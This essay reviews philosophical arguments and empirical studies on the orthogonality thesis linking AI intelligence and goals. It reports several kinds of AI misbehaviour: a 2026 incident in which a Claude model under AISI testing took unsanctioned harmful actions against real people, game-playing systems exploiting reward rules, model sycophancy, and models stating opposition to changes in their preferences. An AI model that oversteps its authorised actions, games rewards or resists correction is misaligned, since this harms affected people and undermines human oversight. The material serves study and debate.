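Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. Even ethical reasoning, he says, could help a paperclip maximiser predict what people will do. He then discusses the four claims about reflection that Müller and Cannon think a defender of the thesis might make.

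He rejects two of them by definition. A machine that couldn't reflect on its goals would fall short of people in one respect, so it would not be a superintelligence. And a machine couldn't revise its goals and then fail to act on the new ones, because he defines a machine's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. He is unsure whether a superintelligence would choose to reflect on its final goals. People do so more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more, but this may depend on its design.

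That leaves the question of whether it would ever revise a final goal. Häggström thinks that it rarely would:

1. Something prompts a paperclip maximiser to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal.
2. To answer, it needs a standard for comparing goals.
3. It has not changed its goal yet, so its standard is the number of paperclips.
4. In most situations, it will get more paperclips by keeping its present goal.
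5. So it keeps its present goal.

This is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's Gandhi example. Müller and Cannon would reject step 3, because they think a general intelligence could judge its goals by some other standard. They cite the philosopher Olav Vassend, who points out that formal decision theory doesn't rule out an agent revising its utility function. Step 3 is therefore an assumption about how the machine works, and it could be true of some machines and false of others. The orthogonality thesis only requires it to be true of some very capable ones.

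Häggström allows for exceptions in which an AI would change its goal. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its code. The captor offers to make and maintain a heap of a hundred quadrillion paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser agrees and rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

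### When stability becomes true by definition

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view, see that preserving ecosystems was really better, and switch. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do, rather than maximising paperclips.

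Like Miles's answer about stamps, this makes the stability of final goals true by definition, so we can no longer use it to predict what any machine will do. Final goals can still change, as the captured maximiser's does, but by definition an agent gives up a final goal only in order to serve that goal.

Häggström's answer to Lindenfors assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of the theory he is defending. He admits that there is "a bit of circularity to it".

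However, this definition does not make the orthogonality thesis true. In the toy world from the first section, every design that reached a skill of 70 ended up with goal B. Even if we say that the designs that seemed to begin with goal A really had the goal "A until I reach 70, then B", there would still be no agent with a skill of 90 that wanted A, so the thesis would still be false. A strict definition of "final goal" makes it easy to say that final goals are stable, but harder to show that a highly intelligent agent can have any final goal.

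A blogger on the other side of the debate, who criticised Bostrom, reached the same definition. The blogger first made a more direct charge than Müller and Cannon do, that Bostrom assumes what he set out to prove if he implicitly defines intelligence as something that produces beliefs but not desires. Bostrom's definition is not quite that, since it includes planning and means-ends reasoning, which involve more than forming beliefs. The blogger had a better objection to Bostrom's suggestion that a strong enough standing desire could outweigh any motivating beliefs. If a medical treatment made someone who desperately wants a drug much more intelligent, we couldn't take it for granted that the craving would survive.

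This is a doubt about what happens to a desire when a mind improves, not an objection to a definition.

The blogger also argued that a superintelligence would inspect its own code, find the part that represents its goal, and have to ask whether that part represented the goal correctly. It might then try to find out what its makers had intended. Readers answered that a machine runs its code, and will question its goal only if its code makes it do so. The blogger eventually agreed that the thesis was correct, but not that Bostrom's arguments had established it. But the blogger now defined a machine's final goal as whatever it protects and pursues above all else, and acknowledged that this made the claim that a machine would protect its final goal a tautology.

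### What it would take for moral truth to change the goal

Häggström also considers what would have to be true for a paperclip maximiser to give up its goal on moral grounds. He gives three conditions:

- Moral realism: there is an objectively true morality.
- Moral cognitivism, in the form he needs: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
- Moral internalism, again in a strong form: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is must act on it.

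All three are controversial, and Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If only the last one fails, the machine knows it is doing wrong and continues, which is the case of insight without motivation that Müller and Cannon discuss. If all three hold, Häggström accepts that most of his reasoning about stable goals fails. He doubts that all three hold but gives the possibility some probability, so he concludes that it lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

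Müller and Cannon do not say they are moral realists, and they said online that they had tried to avoid assuming realism. They assumed only that the results of reflection would not be random. As a reader replied, this isn't enough to make a reflective machine safe, because reflective machines might reliably conclude that humans are evil for having enslaved them.

Armstrong, whose *General purpose intelligence* argued against convergence, suggested to Häggström that we picture a machine's goal as a point that moves as the machine revises the goal. According to the orthogonality thesis, the point can come to rest almost anywhere. If the three conditions hold, it can come to rest only at the goal that morality prescribes. Between these extremes, there could be several resting points. Designers would then have to find out which were acceptable and start the machine with a goal that would lead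 to one of those.

### The argument restated

In the online discussion, the authors offered a more formal version of the argument they had criticised:

1. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, then AI poses an existential risk.
2. There is a realistic prospect of such an AI.
3. So AI poses an existential risk.

This version is valid as long as "superintelligent" has the same meaning in both premises. Müller and Cannon still doubt premise 2, because they think that a machine able to escape human control would have to widen its frame, and that a machine able to have any goals would have to be incapable of reflecting on them. The first claim raises a real question about which machines are possible, but the second again depends on their reading of the thesis.

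One reader thought that AIXI-tl, the computable version of AIXI, answered Müller and Cannon's argument because it is clearly superintelligent and its goal never changes, though it would need too much computing power to exist in our universe. Another replied that AIXI isn't an example of a system that reasons about its goals and keeps them, because it can't reason about its goals.

The reply works if the claim is that an agent that reflects on its goals will revise them, but not if the claim is that any agent capable enough to be dangerous must be able to reflect on its goals, because AIXI-tl is a counterexample to that, at least in principle. Müller and Cannon could say that AIXI-tl lacks general intelligence, since they treat the ability to reflect on goals as a defining feature of it. But that makes it true by definition that every generally intelligent machine can reflect on its goals,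 and leaves open whether a machine needs general intelligence to escape human control. Any machine small enough to build may be able to widen its frame only by means that also lead it to question its goals, and AIXI-tl can't rule this out because nobody could build it.

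## What the thesis says about trained AI systems, 2022 to 2026

Even if an agent like AIXI-tl is possible in principle, we can learn little from it about the machines people will build. From 2022 onwards, several critics made the same complaint about the orthogonality thesis. They objected that it was too weak to show how dangerous AI would be, not that it was true by definition.

### Three claims under one name

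A critic writing in 2022 separated three claims that people make in the name of the thesis:

1. Almost any final goal could go with high intelligence, so a very intelligent AI would not necessarily be friendly.
2. There is a substantial chance that such an AI would be unfriendly.
3. Intelligence and motivation are almost entirely unrelated, so such an AI would almost certainly be unfriendly.

Suppose a thousand teams each build a superintelligent machine, and 990 of the machines pursue human welfare while the other ten pursue something like making paperclips. This outcome is consistent with the first claim but contradicts the third claim's prediction. Whether it fits the second claim depends on whether one in a hundred counts as substantial.

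The critic accused defenders of switching between the three claims, as Geraschenko had also suspected. In the critic's view, they argue for the first, which is easy to defend, and then discuss the risk from AI as though they had established one of the others. The critic partly blamed the name, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small online poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implied no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. But in a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what was possible, so the polls mainly show that readers were confused.

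Even if intelligence and motivation were unrelated, unfriendly AI would not necessarily be likely. We could not infer what a machine wants from how intelligent it is, but that would also be true if every machine were kind. Near-certain disaster follows only if machines also acquire their goals more or less at random from an enormous range, most of which leaves no room for people. That is a claim about engineering, and the critic gave reasons to doubt it. Most developers want their machines to have goals compatible with human ones, and perhaps no machine can model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility.

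The critic thought the first claim had almost no practical relevance but might still be false, because someone might discover a law that ties motivation to intelligence. So the first claim can't be true by definition. By this stage, "trivial" often meant "too weak to be worth saying". A comment on the post *orthogonality is expensive* uses "trivially true" just as loosely, for the claim that a machine with a given goal is physically possible. That claim isn't true by definition either, because no definition of intelligence can determine what is physically possible.

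### What people would get if they built one

In 2023, a blogger who doubted the thesis argued that its defenders should ask what people would actually get if they designed an agent 100,000 times more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann, rather than what kinds of minds we can imagine. We can imagine a brilliant mind that wants only paperclips, but we can also imagine one that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which it denies. Nobody expects a general reasoner to start denying evolution as it becomes more powerful.

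The blogger argued that an AI might well work out what is worth wanting, because developers train modern systems instead of writing values into them. On this view, a system that becomes good at reasoning in general should discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones. Unlike Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, it would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. It would also see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The blogger was about 85% confident that there are objective moral truths but only about 50% confident in the orthogonality thesis, and still put the chance of AI ending humanity at 8%.

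This is a good reply to anyone who treats our ability to imagine a paperclip maximiser as evidence that we could build one. The positive argument is weaker, because it needs moral truths to exist and to motivate any sufficiently intelligent agent, and Häggström doubted that both hold. One reader compared the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each of them coherent. Reasoning leads towards the nearest centre, so an agent that starts in the wrong place may never reach the true one. Another reader thought it circular to assume that an intelligent agent must be rational about its ends. If "intelligent" means that, the convergence thesis rests on a definition, and critics had accused Bostrom of defending the orthogonality thesis in the same way.

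### When any behaviour counts as having a goal

The complaint about definitions came up again in 2024. *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (Belrose, 2024) introduced a video discussion of the thesis with the social psychologist and philosopher Lance Bush. In a comment on the discussion posted elsewhere, Belrose argued that the thesis is trivially true only under bad definitions of "intelligence" and "goal". Belrose also accused Bostrom of inferring that bad goals are probable from the fact that they are possible.

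A commenter defended Bostrom against the second charge by pointing to his separate claim that a machine that values only the decimals of pi would be easier to build. If true, that claim would connect possibility to probability, but the commenter didn't believe it. It is certainly less plausible for systems that learn from human writing, which contains far more about welfare than about valuing the decimals of pi.

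Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* includes a bad definition of "goal". It notes that any agent that makes only finitely many choices can be described as maximising some utility function. We simply assign a utility of 1 to doing exactly what the agent does and 0 to doing anything else. By this standard, a stone maximises the utility of staying where it is, and an agent that chooses by rolling dice maximises the utility of whatever choices it makes. Any behaviour then counts as pursuing a goal, so knowing that an agent has one doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

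If intelligence means success at reaching one's goals, the definition also makes every agent maximally intelligent. The stone succeeds perfectly, and so does everything else, so there are no different levels of intelligence to combine with goals.

But even this doesn't prove the thesis. The trick finds a goal to fit some behaviour, whereas the thesis requires that a very capable agent could pursue a goal specified in advance, such as making paperclips. Redescribing the goals of existing agents doesn't show that such an agent could exist. The stricter test in Armstrong's footnote, which looks for similar outcomes from different starting points, avoids the problem.

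A reply to Belrose, the LessWrong post *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial*, argues that the thesis can't be trivial because it changed people's minds. Yudkowsky had once argued for building a superintelligence to discover and achieve the meaning of life, and he gave this up partly because of his reasoning about orthogonality. This shows that the thesis was useful to him, but not that it has empirical content, because people can also overlook the consequences of a definition. Readers objected that the thesis is compatible with any probability of bad goals, from 0 to 1. One pointed out that it could even encourage someone to hurry, since if an AI can have any goal, one "just" has to give it a good one.

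### Knowing what is right and caring about it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024), Dung considers the objection that moral thinking and intelligence are entangled. The philosopher Peter Railton had suggested in 2020, partly from evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. If so, it would be hard to remove the second ability from a very intelligent machine without damaging the first. Dung notes that, strictly speaking, this is compatible with the thesis, because it makes an immoral superintelligence unlikely rather than impossible, but it would still undermine the argument that AI is dangerous.

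Dung answers that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers without wanting to act on them. If it wants only paperclips, it has no motive to replace that goal with a better one.

This refutes the objection that a brilliant machine would know better. It is less effective against Railton, who was writing about how a machine learns to respond to ethical considerations, which may involve more than giving correct answers. Dung's reply starts with a machine whose only goal is making paperclips, but Railton doubts whether the training that makes a machine brilliant would produce one like that.

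People seem to revise their final goals, but Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This risks counting a goal as final only if nobody ever gives it up, which was also the problem with Häggström's answer to Lindenfors. Dung's better suggestion is that training may fix an AI's goals separately from its reasoning, even if nothing similar happens in people.

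Dung then turns to Häggström's conditions for a machine to give up its goal on moral grounds. Two of them, moral realism and moral internalism, are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. In the form Dung discusses, internalism says that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. He replies that this would not make a superintelligence moral, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist can conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the machine would be just as dangerous. Whether such a machine can be built doesn't depend on how we define "moral judgement" or "intelligence".

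Dung thinks that refuting the thesis would require showing that an agent can't acquire certain abilities without certain final goals. He doubts this because reinforcement learning can make a system very good at pursuing something pointless. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a rule for giving rewards, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. Game-playing systems have learned to exploit mistakes in these rules, for example by moving in circles forever to collect points instead of playing the game as their designers wanted.

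The evidence comes mostly from narrow tasks, and Dung says it is an open question whether a machine could learn to solve a wide range of real-world problems from just any reward rule. He also has to assume that the rule determines the system's goal. But a system rewarded for reaching a door on its left might have learned to go to doors or to go left, and we could tell which only if someone moved the door.

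### Language models and competition

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models. These models learn from human writing, which mixes knowledge and values, and they select answers likely to satisfy their users, so the answers usually have to be both correct and decent. The same way of selecting answers would protect them from the paperclip maximiser's reasoning, because they choose intermediate steps that seem plausible, and wiping out humanity is not a plausible step towards running a paperclip factory.

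If this is right, it describes what language models do by default and may not hold for other kinds of mind. Even a language model can satisfy users without being correct or good. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), which defends the thesis as a claim about logical independence, points out that models have become much more capable in three years and still show sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is to be expected if training rewards user satisfaction and users are sometimes wrong.

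*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts convergence for a different reason. It grants that strange minds are possible but argues that, among agents that compete and improve themselves, those with goals that favour greater intelligence and more options will tend to win. The winners would pursue intelligence itself rather than human morality or paperclips. Commenters replied that the thesis is about what someone who deeply understood intelligence could design from scratch, and that nobody should expect every goal to be equally common among the survivors of a competition. This reply protects the thesis but concedes the critics' point that the thesis can't be used to predict the goals of systems that people train rather than design.

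### Do more capable models want the same things?

Armstrong predicted, in a section he later cut from his paper, that by the eve of the first AIs the thesis would "likely have pretty much collapsed". He thought people could still in theory build an AI with any goal, but the likely outcomes would be the goals its designers wanted or some specific kinds of failure. We can now check this prediction against real systems, although they are evidence only about likely goals and the effects of particular methods.

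Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them, swapping the order to reduce the effect of presentation. They then looked for a set of numbers that would account for the choices, using this formula:

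P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

- P(x over y) is the probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y.
- μ is the average utility of an outcome to the model.
- σ² is the variance, which measures how much that utility fluctuates.
- Φ turns the result into a probability, using the normal bell curve.

If two outcomes have equal averages, the model should choose each half the time. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

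A model fails this test if, for example, it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak, because no averages can fit those choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular in this way, and the numbers fitted larger models' choices better than smaller ones'. Because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance, saying that a model has a utility function is informative here, as it wasn't when we could invent one for a stone.

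Mazeika and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had utilities that were more alike. This suggests that intelligence and values are related among the systems people now build, but it is much weaker evidence that intelligence causes the convergence. The researchers suspect that the models grew alike because they learned from overlapping data. Some of the effect may also come from noise, since smaller models had less consistent preferences, and partly random answers will differ even if the underlying preferences are similar. A pattern among 23 trained models also can't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about all possible minds.

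The models also weren't converging on anything a moral realist would recognise as the truth. The researchers calculated from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

The same study tested whether training could change a model's preferences. The researchers simulated an assembly of citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data, and trained a small version of Meta's Llama model to match its choices. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended answers, it picked the outcome it valued most 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training. So its preferences could change while it still acted on them nearly as often. But the model already agreed with the assembly on most questions, and training it to want only paperclips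 would be a much bigger change.

One result supports the idea that agents try to keep their goals. Researchers described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, and larger models disliked the more serious reversals more strongly. Yudkowsky's Gandhi example would lead us to expect this, but stating a preference differs from resisting a change, and the researchers did not claim that the models resisted.

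Other studies suggest that a model's values depend partly on who trained it. *Value Portrait* (2025) compared 44 models using a psychologist's list of ten basic values, and most models put benevolence, security and self-direction first. Yet *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found hardly any correlation between the values of Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and moderate correlations between two Claude 4 models and between two versions of GPT-4.1. These are only a few pairs, but they fit Armstrong's prediction better than they fit convergence, because the models in each correlated pair share a developer but differ in capability.

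### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Developers can't necessarily adjust a model's values one at a time. Further training on a narrow task can make a model behave badly on a broad range of other questions, though not equally badly on all of them. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one such task to see whether the model could learn it without the wider damage. They did not find a strong run that learned the task as well and behaved better elsewhere. They could also partly predict how badly a model would answer a question after the narrow training from its internal activity on that question beforehand.

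These results are evidence against the view that good conduct comes automatically with capability, since a little narrow training removed it from a capable model. The training also changed much else about the model, which is evidence that not every value can vary freely. But the results don't show whether a patient designer using another method could separate the values, so they don't refute the thesis.

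An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how a capable model can pursue an ordinary task by harmful means. AISI tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test in July 2026 and found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 pursued an attack that nobody had approved.

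This may be a mistake about what was real, rather than Dung's case of a machine that understands morality and doesn't care. Anthropic's *alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes two recurring problems. Claude was reckless in pursuing tasks, and its reasoning was biased, in that it tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that has convinced itself that nothing is real may not be ignoring its moral judgement. Recklessness is closer to Dung's case, but only if the model understood that it was doing harm.

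Even on the worst interpretation, the model was trying to complete a task that people had given it, so the incident can't show that trained models could have any final goal at all. It is more relevant to a point in the LessWrong post *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis*, which accepts that Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" protects an agent's final goal from criticism but treats it as much less relevant to how the agent pursues that goal. Mythos 5 had an ordinary goal and a good grasp of ethics, yet it did not pursue that goal decently.
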